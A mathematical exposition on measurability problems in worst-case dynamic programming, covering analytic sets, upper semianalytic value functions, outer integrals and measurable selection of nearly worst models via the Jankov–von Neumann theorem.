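Let $f$ be a real function of two variables and let $g(x) = \sup_y f(x,y)$. For any number $c$, we have $g(x) > c$ exactly when some $y$ satisfies $f(x,y) > c$. Therefore

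$$\{x : g(x) > c\} = \operatorname{proj}_X \{(x,y) : f(x,y) > c\},$$

where the projection onto $X$ keeps the first coordinate of each point and drops the second. The strict inequality matters. If the supremum at $x$ equals $c$ but no $y$ attains it, then $g(x) \geq c$ although no $y$ satisfies $f(x,y) \geq c$. Jiang (2024), in *Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization*, uses the same identity for worst cases over models that are close to a reference model.

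The projection is the union over all $y$ of the sets $\{x : f(x,y) > c\}$, each of which is Borel if $f$ is. Uncountable suprema are difficult because a σ-algebra need only be closed under countable unions.

This already matters in a problem with two periods. Suppose both outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the decision maker allows every probability measure for the second outcome, whatever the first one was. Take a Borel subset $B$ of the unit square, and let the loss be 1 if $(\omega_1, \omega_2)$ lies in $B$ and 0 otherwise. If some $\omega_2$ puts the pair in $B$, a model that makes this $\omega_2$ certain has an expected loss of 1. If there is no such $\omega_2$, every model has an expected loss of 0. The value function is therefore

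$$V_1(\omega_1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \omega_1 \in \operatorname{proj}(B), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the projection of $B$ is not a Borel set, $V_1$ is not a Borel function.

The loss here takes only two values, and the set of models is the same after every history. Bartl (2016), in *Conditional nonlinear expectations*, also notes that we cannot expect a Borel loss to have a Borel conditional worst case, even when the one-step sets depend as little as possible on the history. Bertsekas (2012), in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, gives the example for a decision maker who minimises a cost, which must then be minus the indicator of $B$. The printed text omits the minus sign.

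### Lebesgue's error

The projection of a Borel set may not be Borel. Mikhail Suslin pointed this out after Henri Lebesgue had argued that such projections are obviously Borel (El Karoui and Tan, 2013, *Capacities, Measurable Selection & Dynamic Programming Part I*). Carassus and Ferhoune (2025), in *Projective functions*, date Suslin's work to 1917.

The mistake is natural because we can build every Borel subset of the square from rectangles by repeated countable unions and intersections, and the projection of a union is the union of the projections. But the projection of an intersection can be smaller than the intersection of the projections. For example, each strip $[0,1] \times (0, 1/n)$ projects onto the whole interval $[0,1]$, but no point lies in all the strips, so the projection of their intersection is empty. El Karoui and Tan show that the rule does hold for certain decreasing sequences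 of sets whose vertical sections are compact. The strips have open vertical sections, and a decreasing sequence of nonempty open sets can have an empty intersection.

Nikolai Lusin, Suslin's teacher, gave a concrete example. Every irrational number between 0 and 1 has a unique continued fraction, so it encodes an infinite sequence of positive integers. Let $x$ encode $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and let $y$ encode $k_1, k_2, \dots$. Let $B$ be the set of pairs $(x,y)$ for which $k_1 < k_2 < \dots$ and each of the numbers $a_{k_1}, a_{k_2}, \dots$ divides the next. Each of these countably many conditions defines a Borel set, so $B$ is Borel. The projection of $B$ onto the first coordinate is the set of all $x$ whose sequence has an infinite subsequence in which each number divides the next. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … has such a subsequence, 1, 2, 4, 8, …, but the sequence of primes does not. Lusin proved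 that this projection is not Borel.

If the loss event is this $B$, the value function is no longer Borel after one step of the recursion, so we need a wider class of functions whose expectations are still defined.

### Analytic sets and universal measurability

A subset of a Polish space $Y$ is *analytic* if it is the projection onto $Y$ of a Borel subset of $Y \times Z$ for some Polish space $Z$. Every Borel set is analytic. The projection of an analytic set is analytic, because two successive projections amount to a single projection. Countable unions and intersections of analytic sets are analytic, and so are images and preimages of analytic sets under Borel maps.

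The complement of an analytic set is called *coanalytic*, and it need not be analytic. A diagonal argument proves this. There is an analytic subset $U$ of the unit square whose sections $U_x = \{y : (x,y) \in U\}$ include every analytic subset of $[0,1]$. Let $D$ be the set of all $x$ with $x \in U_x$. $D$ is analytic because it is the preimage of $U$ under the map that sends $x$ to $(x,x)$. If the complement of $D$ were analytic, it would equal $U_z$ for some $z$. Then $z$ would be in $U_z$ exactly when it was not in $D$, that is, exactly when it was not in $U_z$. This is impossible, so the complement of $D$ is not analytic, and $D$ is not Borel.

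The analytic sets therefore do not form a σ-algebra, and to integrate we need a σ-algebra that contains them. For a probability measure $P$, the *completion* of the Borel σ-algebra is generated by the Borel sets and all subsets of Borel sets that have $P$-probability zero. The *universal σ-algebra* consists of the sets that belong to this completion for every $P$. A set is therefore universally measurable if, for each $P$, it differs from some Borel set, which may depend on $P$, only inside a set of $P$-probability zero. Every probability measure on the Borel sets extends in exactly one way to the universal σ-algebra.

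Every analytic set is universally measurable. El Karoui and Tan derive this for projections of Borel sets from Gustave Choquet's theory of capacities, which are set functions that share some properties of measures but need not be additive. The outer probability of a set is the infimum of the probabilities of the Borel sets that contain it. Let $A$ be the projection of a Borel set $B$, and fix a probability measure $P$. Choquet's theorem provides increasing subsets $L_1, L_2, \dots$ of $B$, with compact sections and measurable projections, such that the outer probability of $A$ exceeds the probability of the projection of $L_n$ by at most $1/n$. The union of these projections is a measurable subset of $A$ with the same outer probability as $A$, so the two differ by a set of probability zero. This holds for every $P$, so $A$ is universally measurable.

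A function $f$ is *upper semianalytic* if the set $\{f > c\}$ is analytic for every real $c$. Borel functions and indicators of analytic sets are upper semianalytic. Since analytic sets are universally measurable, every upper semianalytic function that is bounded above or below has an expectation under every model. If the function is unbounded both above and below, the expectation may take the form $\infty - \infty$, which Bouchard and Nutz set equal to $-\infty$.

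The definition of an upper semianalytic function treats large and small values differently, and it suits suprema. If $f$ and $-f$ are both upper semianalytic, then $f$ is Borel, because a set that is both analytic and coanalytic is Borel. Problems with infima use lower semianalytic functions, whose negatives are upper semianalytic.

### One step of the recursion

Bertsekas and Shreve developed the theory for dynamic programming in *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978). They minimise costs, so their results concern infima and lower semianalytic functions. Changing the sign gives the versions used here.

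Suppose $V_{t+1}$ is bounded and upper semianalytic. We want to show that $V_t$ is upper semianalytic too. For each history $\omega$, $V_t(\omega)$ is the supremum of the expectations of $V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)$ under the models in $\mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$.

Fixing the history $\omega$ means composing $V_{t+1}$ with the Borel map that sends the next outcome $\omega'$ to $(\omega, \omega')$. For any Borel map $h$, the set where $V_{t+1} \circ h$ exceeds $c$ is the preimage under $h$ of the analytic set $\{V_{t+1} > c\}$. This analytic set is the projection of some Borel set $B$, so its preimage is the projection of the set of pairs $(y,z)$ with $(h(y), z) \in B$. That set of pairs is Borel because $h$ is Borel, so the preimage is analytic.

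For the expectation, it isn't enough to consider one model at a time, because the supremum will range over models. We need the function

$$(\omega, P) \mapsto E_P\big[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big]$$

to be upper semianalytic in the history and the model together. Proposition 7.48 of *Stochastic Optimal Control* implies this. In the form needed here, it states that integrating an upper semianalytic function against a Borel kernel gives an upper semianalytic function. We apply it with the pair $(\omega, P)$ as the parameter and the measure $P$ itself as the kernel.

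The proof of the proposition starts with Borel functions. If $g$ is bounded and continuous, then $E_P[g(\omega, \cdot)]$ is continuous in $(\omega, P)$. The set of bounded functions $g$ for which this expectation is Borel in $(\omega, P)$ is closed under sums and bounded increasing limits. A standard argument, which Nutz and van Handel also use, then shows that the expectation is Borel for every bounded Borel $g$.

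The extension to upper semianalytic functions uses another projection. Bertsekas and Shreve note that every lower semianalytic function is the infimum, over an extra variable, of some Borel function. After a change of sign, we can write

$$V_{t+1}(\omega, \omega') = \sup_z f(\omega, \omega', z)$$

with $f$ Borel and bounded. Now let $m$ be a joint distribution of $\omega'$ and $z$ whose first marginal is $P$, so that $\omega'$ has the distribution $P$ under $m$. Jiang proves an identity which here becomes

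$$E_P\big[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big] = \sup_m E_m\big[f(\omega, \cdot, \cdot)\big],$$

where the supremum is over all such $m$. No $m$ can exceed the left side, because $f$ never exceeds $V_{t+1}$. To come within any $\varepsilon$ of it, one picks a nearly best $z$ for each $\omega'$ in a measurable way, which a selection theorem makes possible.

Therefore $E_P[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)] > c$ exactly when some $m$ with first marginal $P$ satisfies $E_m[f(\omega, \cdot, \cdot)] > c$. The triples $(\omega, P, m)$ that meet these two conditions form a Borel set, by the result for Borel functions. Projecting this set onto $(\omega, P)$ gives the set of pairs with $E_P[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)] > c$, so that set is analytic.

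What remains is the supremum over the one-step set. The *graph* of $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the set of all pairs $(\omega, P)$ with $P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$. Bouchard and Nutz assume that it is analytic. By the projection identity,

$$\{V_t > c\} = \operatorname{proj}_{\Omega_t} \Big( \operatorname{graph}(\mathcal{P}_t) \cap \big\{(\omega, P) : E_P[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)] > c\big\} \Big).$$

Both sets inside the brackets are analytic, so their intersection is analytic, and so is its projection. Proposition 7.47 is the basic version of this result, with the infimum taken over a whole space. *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) proves the version with an analytic constraint.

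The value function $V_t$ is therefore upper semianalytic. It is also bounded, so the argument applies again at time $t-1$. If the loss $\xi$ is bounded and upper semianalytic, so is every value function down to $V_0$. Truncation extends this to losses that are bounded only above or only below.

The same operator appeared in the 1970s in the theory of gambling houses, as El Karoui and Tan describe it. A gambler with wealth $x$ may choose any distribution of gains from a set $J_x$ and wants the largest expected reward. The sets $J_x$ have an analytic graph, and solving several rounds backwards gives the same value as optimising over all the gambler's strategies at once. In the worst-case problem with a fixed loss, nature is the gambler and the loss is its reward.

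### When the graph is analytic

The assumption about the graph is usually easy to check for explicitly defined sets of models. If every measure is allowed, the graph is the whole product space. If the chance of a price rise must lie between two bounds that are Borel functions of the history, the graph consists of the pairs $(\omega, P)$ that satisfy two Borel inequalities. Requiring the expected price change to be zero, when that expectation exists, is also a Borel condition on the pair. With a single model, the graph is that of a Borel kernel and is therefore Borel.

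If the assumption fails, the value functions may not even be Lebesgue measurable. Let $E$ be any subset of $[0,1]$, and suppose the second outcome is either 0 or 1. If the first outcome lies in $E$, the decision maker allows every probability of a 1. Otherwise, the decision maker allows only probability 0. With a loss equal to the second outcome, $V_1$ is the indicator of $E$. If $E$ is not Lebesgue measurable, $V_1$ has no expectation under the uniform distribution, even though the loss is continuous.

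Bartl's main theorem gives another reason to work with analytic graphs, because it derives them from properties of conditional values rather than assuming them. It starts from a rule that assigns a conditional value to every bounded upper semianalytic loss. The rule must be monotone and sublinear, leave losses that are already known unchanged, and give upper semianalytic values. Bartl proves that such a rule is a worst-case expectation over compact, convex one-step sets with an analytic graph if and only if it satisfies two continuity conditions, one for increasing sequences of losses and one for decreasing sequences of continuous losses.

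### Which operations are safe

The recursion for a fixed loss works because it avoids certain operations. In the table, $f$, $g$ and $f_n$ are upper semianalytic and $A$ is an analytic set that is not Borel.

| Operation | Still upper semianalytic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sum $f + g$ | Yes, if $\infty - \infty$ never occurs | $\{f+g>c\}$ is the union of $\{f>r\} \cap \{g>c-r\}$ over rational $r$ |
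| Countable supremum | Yes | $\{\sup_n f_n > c\}$ is the union of the sets $\{f_n > c\}$ |
| Countable infimum | Yes | $\{\inf_n f_n > c\} = \bigcup_k \bigcap_n \{f_n > c + 1/k\}$ |
| Uncountable supremum over an analytic graph | Yes | Projection of an analytic set |
| Uncountable infimum | Not always | Requires the complement of a projection |
| Difference $f - g$ | Not always | With $f = 0$ and $g = 1_A$, the set $\{f-g>-1\}$ is the complement of $A$ |
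| Composition $f \circ h$ with a Borel map $h$ | Yes | Borel preimages of analytic sets are analytic |
| Composition $h \circ f$ with a Borel function $h$ | Not always | $h(x) = -x$ reverses the sign |
| Integral against a Borel kernel | Yes | Proposition 7.48 |
| Integral against a universally measurable kernel | Not always | The kernel may give an outcome probability 1 on the complement of $A$ and 0 on $A$ |

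The countable and uncountable infima differ because analytic sets allow countable intersections but not complements. For a Borel function $f$ of two variables,

$$\{x : \inf_y f(x,y) \geq c\} = X \setminus \operatorname{proj}_X \{(x,y) : f(x,y) < c\},$$

which is coanalytic. An infimum over countably many actions does no harm, but an infimum over a continuum of actions can take the value function out of the class.

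An increasing function of an upper semianalytic loss $f$ is also upper semianalytic, because the set where the result exceeds $c$ is empty, the whole space, or of the form $\{f > d\}$ or $\{f \geq d\}$, and $\{f \geq d\}$ is the intersection of the analytic sets $\{f > d - 1/k\}$. This can fail for a function that rises and then falls. For example, the payoff of a contract that pays only when the loss lies in a middle range may not be upper semianalytic. If the loss is Borel, all these compositions are Borel and the problem does not arise.

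The universally measurable kernels from which Bouchard and Nutz build their multi-period models don't cause a problem in the recursion, because it never integrates a value function against a fixed kernel of this kind. It computes the expectation as a function of the history and the model together, where the kernel is Borel, and then takes the supremum over models.

### Why not use all universally measurable functions?

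Every upper semianalytic function is universally measurable, and almost all the operations the table rules out are allowed for universally measurable functions. Their differences, products and compositions are universally measurable when defined. So are their integrals against universally measurable kernels, according to *Measure Theoretic Issues*, an appendix on dynamic programming. It would be convenient to drop analytic sets and assume only that losses and one-step sets are universally measurable.

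The recursion requires projections, but the projection of a universally measurable subset of the square need not be universally measurable.

We can construct an example using the axiom of choice. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest size that a subset of $[0,1]$ can have without being a Lebesgue null set. Take a set $E$ of size $\kappa$ that is not Lebesgue measurable, and list its points in a well-ordered sequence $(x_\alpha)$ in which every point has fewer than $\kappa$ predecessors. For each $\alpha$, there are fewer than $\kappa$ points up to and including $x_\alpha$, so they lie in a null set $H_\alpha$ that is a countable intersection of open sets. We can encode each such set by a number $c$ in $[0,1]$ so that "$y$ lies in the set encoded by $c$" is a Borel condition on $(c,y)$. Let $c_\alpha$ be a code for $H_\alpha$, and let $X$ be the set of all pairs $(x_\alpha, c_\alpha)$. The projection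 of $X$ onto the first coordinate is $E$.

The set $X$ is universally measurable because it is null for every probability measure on the square that gives each single point probability zero. Suppose that it were not null for such a measure $\nu$. Restrict $\nu$ to a smallest Borel set around $X$ and rescale it to a probability measure. Draw $(x,c)$ from this measure and, independently, draw $y$ uniformly from $[0,1]$. We can compute the chance that $y$ lies in the set encoded by $c$ in two ways:

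- For every point $(x,c)$ of $X$, the encoded set is null, so the chance is 0. By Fubini's theorem, for almost every fixed $y$ the chance over the draw of $(x,c)$ must then also be 0.
- For every fixed $y$ in $E$, the encoded set contains $y$ for all points of $X$ except fewer than $\kappa$ of them. So few points are null under $\nu$, because every measure without point masses is equivalent to Lebesgue measure up to a relabelling of the space. The chance is therefore 1.

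The set $E$ would then be null, but null sets are measurable and $E$ is not. Measures with point masses cause no trouble, because they add at most countably many points of $X$.

If the loss is the indicator of $X$ and every model is allowed in the second period, then $V_1$ is the indicator of $E$. $V_1$ has no expectation under the uniform distribution, so the recursion stops after one step.

The difficulty can arise even for coanalytic sets, which are much simpler and always universally measurable. Carassus and Ferhoune recount that in 1938 Kurt Gödel announced that some coanalytic set has a projection that is not Lebesgue measurable in the constructible universe, a particular model of set theory. The usual axioms therefore cannot prove that projections of coanalytic sets are always measurable, and a 1970 result of Robert Solovay shows that they cannot disprove it either. *Universally measurable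 sets may all be Delta^1_2* (2020) contains further models of set theory in which some coanalytic set has a projection that is not universally measurable.

The universal σ-algebra is also much larger than the recursion requires. Shreve and Bertsekas note that under the continuum hypothesis an uncountable space has more universally measurable sets than sets in the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets. But composing two functions that are measurable with respect to that smaller σ-algebra can give one that is not. The "C-sets" of E. Selivanovskij lie between the two and form the smallest σ-algebra that contains the analytic sets and for which compositions of measurable functions are measurable. Shreve and Bertsekas show that their results still hold with C-sets in place of universally measurable sets.

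Even with a better σ-algebra for plans and kernels, value functions still need to be semianalytic. Any σ-algebra that contains the analytic sets also contains the coanalytic sets, whose projections can cause the same problem. The usual theory therefore uses semianalytic value functions and universally measurable kernels and plans.

### Outer integrals

Outer integrals, mentioned in the first section, avoid the question because they do not require measurability. For a function $f \geq 0$, Shreve and Bertsekas define

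$$\int^* f \, dP = \inf \left\{ \int g \, dP : g \geq f, \ g \text{ measurable} \right\}.$$

For a general $f$, the outer integral is defined as the outer integral of its positive part minus the outer integral of its negative part. With this definition, the recursion holds for a decision maker who may use any function as a plan, as long as no optimal cost equals $-\infty$. This result requires no topology on the states or actions, and no analytic sets.

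The outer integral, however, lacks basic properties of an expectation, such as additivity. Let $P$ be Lebesgue measure on $[0,1]$, and let $E$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ such that both $E$ and its complement have outer measure 1. If one bet loses 1 on $E$ and another loses 1 on the complement, each loss has outer integral 1. Holding both bets always loses 1, so the outer integral of the total loss is 1, not 2.

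The urn bets in the first section were also subadditive, but there the decision maker had several models, whereas here there is only one. Lebesgue measure has extensions that give $E$ any probability from 0 to 1, and the outer integral of the first bet equals its expected loss under the worst of these extensions. The method therefore adds ambiguity that was not in the decision maker's set of models.

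Adding a sure amount to a bet causes a further problem. Suppose a bet loses 1 on $E$ and gains 1 elsewhere. Its positive and negative parts both have outer integral 1, so its value is $1 - 1 = 0$. Adding a sure loss of 1 gives a bet that loses 2 on $E$ and nothing elsewhere, which has value 2. The sure loss therefore raises the value by 2, whereas it would raise a worst-case expectation by exactly 1.

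We could instead apply the infimum formula directly to functions of either sign. Any measurable function that lies above the bet is at least 1 almost everywhere, so the bet now has value 1 rather than 0, and adding a sure loss of 1 raises this to 2, as it should. But the opposite bet, which gains 1 on $E$ and loses 1 elsewhere, also has value 1. Reversing gains and losses no longer reverses the sign of the value, so results for costs do not carry over to rewards by a change of sign.

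Outer integrals can also fail to preserve increasing limits. Shreve and Bertsekas divide $[0,1)$ into countably many disjoint sets $F_0, F_1, \dots$ such that for every $n$ the union of $F_n, F_{n+1}, \dots$ has outer measure 1. Let $f_n$ be $-1$ on this union and 0 elsewhere. At each point, $f_n$ rises to 0 as $n$ grows, but its outer integral is $-1$ for every $n$, so the integrals do not converge to 0. The monotone convergence theorem holds for outer integrals of nonnegative functions, but it fails for these negative-valued $f_n$.

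If two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, their ordinary integrals differ by at most $\varepsilon$, but their outer integrals can differ by $2\varepsilon$. A proof that uses nearly optimal actions in each period therefore needs smaller tolerances.

These defects do not arise for bounded upper semianalytic functions, because such functions are universally measurable and their outer integrals equal their ordinary integrals. The recursion therefore has the same values with outer integrals as with ordinary expectations when the loss is upper semianalytic and the one-step sets have analytic graphs.

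## Choosing a nearly worst model after every history

Analytic sets resolve the measurability of the value functions. The recursion also needs a measurable selector, which *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023), a teaching note, lists as the other key assumption on general spaces. We must choose a nearly worst model after every history, and these choices must form a kernel.

### Why separate choices are not enough

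Suppose the first outcome is uniform on $[0,1]$, the second is 0 or 1 with any probabilities, and the loss doesn't depend on the second outcome. Then every model for the second outcome is a worst one. Let $E$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ that is not Lebesgue measurable, and suppose we choose the model "certainly 1" if the first outcome lies in $E$ and "certainly 0" otherwise. Each choice is a worst model given the first outcome, but together the choices do not define a two-period model, because the probability that the second outcome is 1 would have to be the probability of $E$, which does not exist.

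Requiring the choice of model to be measurable doesn't lower the worst-case expected loss. Any model chosen after $\omega_1$ has expected loss at most $V_1(\omega_1)$, and a measurable selector that comes within $\varepsilon$ of $V_1$ everywhere comes within $\varepsilon$ of the integral of $V_1$. *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* contains a similar result for a player who collects rewards. Restricting the player to measurable policies doesn't lower the optimal reward, provided that nonmeasurable policies are valued by lower integrals (the lower integral of a function is the largest integral of a measurable function below it).

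An exactly worst model may not exist, so we ask only for a nearly worst one. Let the first outcome $\omega$ lie in $[0,1]$ and the second outcome $y$ in $[0,1)$, let the loss be $\omega y$, and allow every distribution of $y$. The expected loss after $\omega$ is $\omega$ times the mean of $y$. The mean can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals 1, so $V_1(\omega) = \omega$, and no model attains it unless $\omega = 0$. The model that makes $y = 1 - \varepsilon$ certain has loss $\omega - \varepsilon\omega$, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum.

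Here one formula serves all histories at once. In general there is no formula, and one needs a theorem.

### The Jankov–von Neumann theorem

Let $X$ and $Y$ be Polish spaces and let $A$ be an analytic subset of $X \times Y$. The theorem states that there is a function $\varphi$ from the projection of $A$ onto $X$ to $Y$ such that

$$(x, \varphi(x)) \in A \quad \text{for every } x \in \operatorname{proj}_X(A),$$

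and such that $\varphi$ is *analytically measurable*, meaning that the preimage of every Borel set belongs to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets. Shreve and Bertsekas remark that the result often goes under von Neumann's name alone, although Jankov proved it too.

If $Y$ is the half-line $[0,\infty)$ and the set of $y$ with $(x,y) \in A$ is compact for each $x$, we can select the smallest $y$ in each set. This can fail without compactness, since an open interval, for example, has no smallest element. El Karoui and Tan therefore apply the method to subsets of $A$ with compact sections, which exist by Choquet's theorem. These subsets depend on a probability measure on $X$, so the selector does too.

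One can avoid the measure by looking for a smallest element in a different space. Every nonempty analytic set is the image, under a continuous map, of the space of infinite sequences of positive integers. Let $f$ be such a map onto $A$. For each $x$ in the projection, let $S_x$ be the set of sequences $s$ for which the first coordinate of $f(s)$ is $x$. This set is nonempty and closed, so it has a first member $s(x)$ in dictionary order. The first entry of $s(x)$ is the smallest first entry that occurs in $S_x$, its second entry is the smallest that occurs after that first entry, and so on. This sequence is a limit of members of $S_x$ and therefore belongs to $S_x$. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the second coordinate of $f(s(x))$. Then $(x, \varphi(x))$ lies in $A$.

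We still have to check that $\varphi$ is measurable. The sequence $s(x)$ comes before a given sequence $t$ exactly when some member of $S_x$ does. The set of such $x$ is the image of an open set of sequences under a continuous map, so it is analytic. As $t$ varies, the sets of sequences that come before $t$ generate the Borel sets of the sequence space. So $x \mapsto s(x)$ is analytically measurable, and so is $\varphi$, which is a continuous function of $s(x)$.

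### From the theorem to a nearly worst model

The theorem concerns selecting a point from a set, not maximising. Shreve and Bertsekas use it to derive a result about infima by dividing the values into bands. Their argument, with the signs changed, is as follows.

Write $F(\omega, P) = E_P[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)]$ for the expected loss under the one-step model $P$, so that $V_t(\omega)$ is the supremum of $F(\omega, P)$ over $P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$. Assume that the graph of $\mathcal{P}_t$ is analytic and $F$ is upper semianalytic, as before. Fix $\varepsilon > 0$ and, for every integer $k$, define

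$$A_k = \{(\omega, P) : P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega),\ F(\omega,P) > k\varepsilon\}, \qquad B_k = \{\omega : k\varepsilon < V_t(\omega) \le (k+1)\varepsilon\}.$$

The set $A_k$ is analytic, so the Jankov–von Neumann theorem gives a selector $Q_k$ from it. If $\omega$ is in the band $B_k$, the supremum exceeds $k\varepsilon$, so some model does too, and $Q_k(\omega)$ exists. It satisfies

$$F(\omega, Q_k(\omega)) > k\varepsilon \ge V_t(\omega) - \varepsilon.$$

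The joined rule uses $Q_k$ on the band $B_k$ for every $k$. It is analytically measurable because there are countably many bands and each is the difference of two analytic sets. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum at every history where $V_t$ is finite.

In the example with loss $\omega y$, take $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\omega = 0.6$. The value 0.6 lies in the band from 0.5 to 0.75, so the selector must pick a distribution with $0.6\,E[y] > 0.5$, which means a mean above $5/6$. The distribution that sets $y = 0.9$ with certainty qualifies, since its expected loss is 0.54.

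Infinite values need a separate clause. Suppose the next outcome is a positive integer, the loss equals that outcome, and the one-step set consists of all distributions with a finite mean. The worst-case loss is $+\infty$, and no model comes within $\varepsilon$ of that. One asks instead for an expected loss of at least $1/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. To get it, choose an integer $k \ge 1/\varepsilon^2$ and use $Q_k$ wherever $V_t = +\infty$, since then $k\varepsilon \ge 1/\varepsilon$. If $V_t(\omega) = -\infty$, every allowed model has expected loss $-\infty$ and any selector from the graph will do. An ε-optimal selector $P_t$ therefore satisfies

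$$F(\omega, P_t(\omega)) \ge \begin{cases} V_t(\omega) - \varepsilon & \text{if } V_t(\omega) < \infty, \\ 1/\varepsilon & \text{if } V_t(\omega) = \infty. \end{cases}$$

A stronger form of the result picks an exactly worst model wherever one exists. Shreve and Bertsekas prove it by treating the loss level $b$ as an extra variable. The triples $(\omega, P, b)$ with $P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ and $F(\omega, P) \ge b$ form an analytic set, so there is an analytically measurable rule $\rho(\omega, b)$ that picks a model with expected loss at least $b$ whenever one exists. Setting $b = V_t(\omega)$ gives a worst model at every history that has one. At all other histories, we keep the ε-optimal selector from the bands. The combined rule is universally measurable.

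### Three grades of selector

Bertsekas and Shreve set out three versions of the selection theorem, which differ in how regular the selector is and in where it works.

| Selector | Comes within ε at | Also attains the supremum where possible? | Do such maps compose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borel | almost every history, under one measure fixed in advance | Yes, almost everywhere | Yes |
| Analytically measurable | every history | Unknown in 1978 | Not always |
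| Universally measurable | every history | Yes | Yes |

The analytically measurable version goes back to Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin (1974). In *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*, they found ε-optimal strategies of this kind for problems with any finite number of moves. The "unknown" entry in the table comes from Shreve, who knew only of an attaining selector that is a composition of two analytically measurable maps. *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming* shows that the wider class of universally measurable policies gives the basic results of dynamic programming in their strongest form.

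The Borel version follows from the universally measurable one, because for any probability measure a universally measurable map agrees with some Borel map outside a null set. A Borel selector that works at every history need not exist. Take again the loss that is 1 on a Borel subset $B$ of the unit square and 0 elsewhere, whose value function is the indicator of the projection of $B$. Suppose the expected loss under some Borel kernel were within $1/4$ of this value function everywhere. That expected loss would be a Borel function of the first outcome, at least $3/4$ on the projection and 0 elsewhere. The projection would then be a Borel set, which is false for Lusin's $B$.

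This example has many Borel kernels, since any constant one is allowed. But Yu (2022) explains in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* that a nearly optimal selector must choose from the set of pairs beyond a given level, such as the sets $A_k$ above, and that this set may have no Borel selector even if the set of all allowed pairs has one.

The qualifier "almost every" does not matter for a single decision maker with one trusted model and a fixed starting state. Bertsekas and Shreve note that any universally measurable policy then has a Borel counterpart with the same cost, so the optimal cost is the same for both classes of policy. The difference appears only when one rule has to work from all starting states.

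But a rule that works only almost everywhere is hard to use in backward recursion. Before choosing a selector for period $t$, one must specify the measure on histories under which the exceptional set should be null. That measure depends on the choices for earlier periods, which the recursion has not reached yet. Shreve and Bertsekas also object on practical grounds that the distribution of the starting state may be unknown, or may change when the system runs again, and then one has to compute a new policy. The problem is worse with a set of models, because a set of histories that is null under one model can have probability 1 under another.

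### What composition does to measurability

The expected loss under the model chosen by the selector $P_t$ is $F(\omega, P_t(\omega))$, the composition of the upper semianalytic function $F$ with the map $\omega \mapsto (\omega, P_t(\omega))$. Taking actions in sequence also leads to compositions, because the second action depends on a state that the first action helped to produce.

Universally measurable maps compose without trouble. Let $g: X \to Y$ and $h: Y \to Z$ be universally measurable, let $C \subseteq Z$ be Borel, and let $U = h^{-1}(C)$. Given a probability measure $P$ on $X$, let $Q$ be the distribution of $g(x)$ when $x$ has distribution $P$. Since $U$ is universally measurable, it lies between two Borel sets $C_1 \subseteq U \subseteq C_2$ whose difference has $Q$-probability zero. Therefore

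$$g^{-1}(C_1) \subseteq g^{-1}(U) \subseteq g^{-1}(C_2),$$

and the two outer sets differ by a set of $P$-probability zero. This makes $g^{-1}(U)$ measurable for the completion of $P$, and $P$ was arbitrary.

With analytically measurable maps the argument breaks down, because the definition covers preimages of Borel sets only, while $h^{-1}(C)$ may be an analytic set that is not Borel. A diagonal argument, like the one for complements of analytic sets, shows that the failure is real. We use two analytic sets:

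- $U$, a subset of the unit square whose sections $U_x$ include every analytic subset of $[0,1]$;
- $W$, a subset of $[0,1] \times \{0,1\}^{\mathbb{N}}$ whose sections include every Borel set of infinite 0–1 sequences.

Let each $x$ in $[0,1]$ encode a sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ of numbers in $[0,1]$, in a Borel way and so that every such sequence has a code. Let $b_n(x)$ be 1 if $x \in U_{x_n}$ and 0 if not, and put

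$$g(x) = \big(x_0,\ (b_1(x), b_2(x), \dots)\big).$$

Each set $\{b_n = 1\}$ is analytic, so $g$ is analytically measurable. The indicator $h$ of $W$ is also analytically measurable. Let $S$ be the set of $x$ with $h(g(x)) = 1$.

Suppose $S$ belonged to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets. Then its complement would too. Each set in a generated σ-algebra depends on only countably many of the generating sets, so there would be analytic sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$ and a Borel set $T$ of 0–1 sequences such that $x \notin S$ exactly when the sequence of indicators $1_{A_1}(x), 1_{A_2}(x), \dots$ lies in $T$. Choose $x$ so that $U_{x_n} = A_n$ for every $n \ge 1$ and $W_{x_0} = T$. For this $x$, the sequence $b_1(x), b_2(x), \dots$ is that sequence of indicators. So $x \in S$ if and only if the sequence lies in $T$, that is, if and only if $x \notin S$. This is a contradiction, so $h \circ g$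 is not analytically measurable.

The function $F(\omega, P_t(\omega))$ may therefore fail to be analytically measurable even if $P_t$ is. It is still universally measurable, which is enough for integration.

### Essential suprema and reference measures

If the set of models is dominated, one can avoid analytic sets. In the simplest case, every model $Q$ has the same null sets as one reference measure $R$. The expected loss given the history, $c_Q(\omega)$, is then well defined outside an $R$-null set. The *essential supremum* of these functions is the smallest measurable function that is at least as large as each $c_Q$ outside an $R$-null set, which may depend on $Q$. It equals, up to a null set, the supremum of some countable subfamily $c_{Q_1}, c_{Q_2}, \dots$, and a countable supremum of Borel functions is Borel.

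Selection also becomes easy, because after each history we can use the first $Q_n$ in the list whose $c_{Q_n}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum (assuming the supremum is finite). This rule splits the histories into countably many measurable pieces, and if the set of models is closed under pasting, the model pasted together from these choices also belongs to the set.

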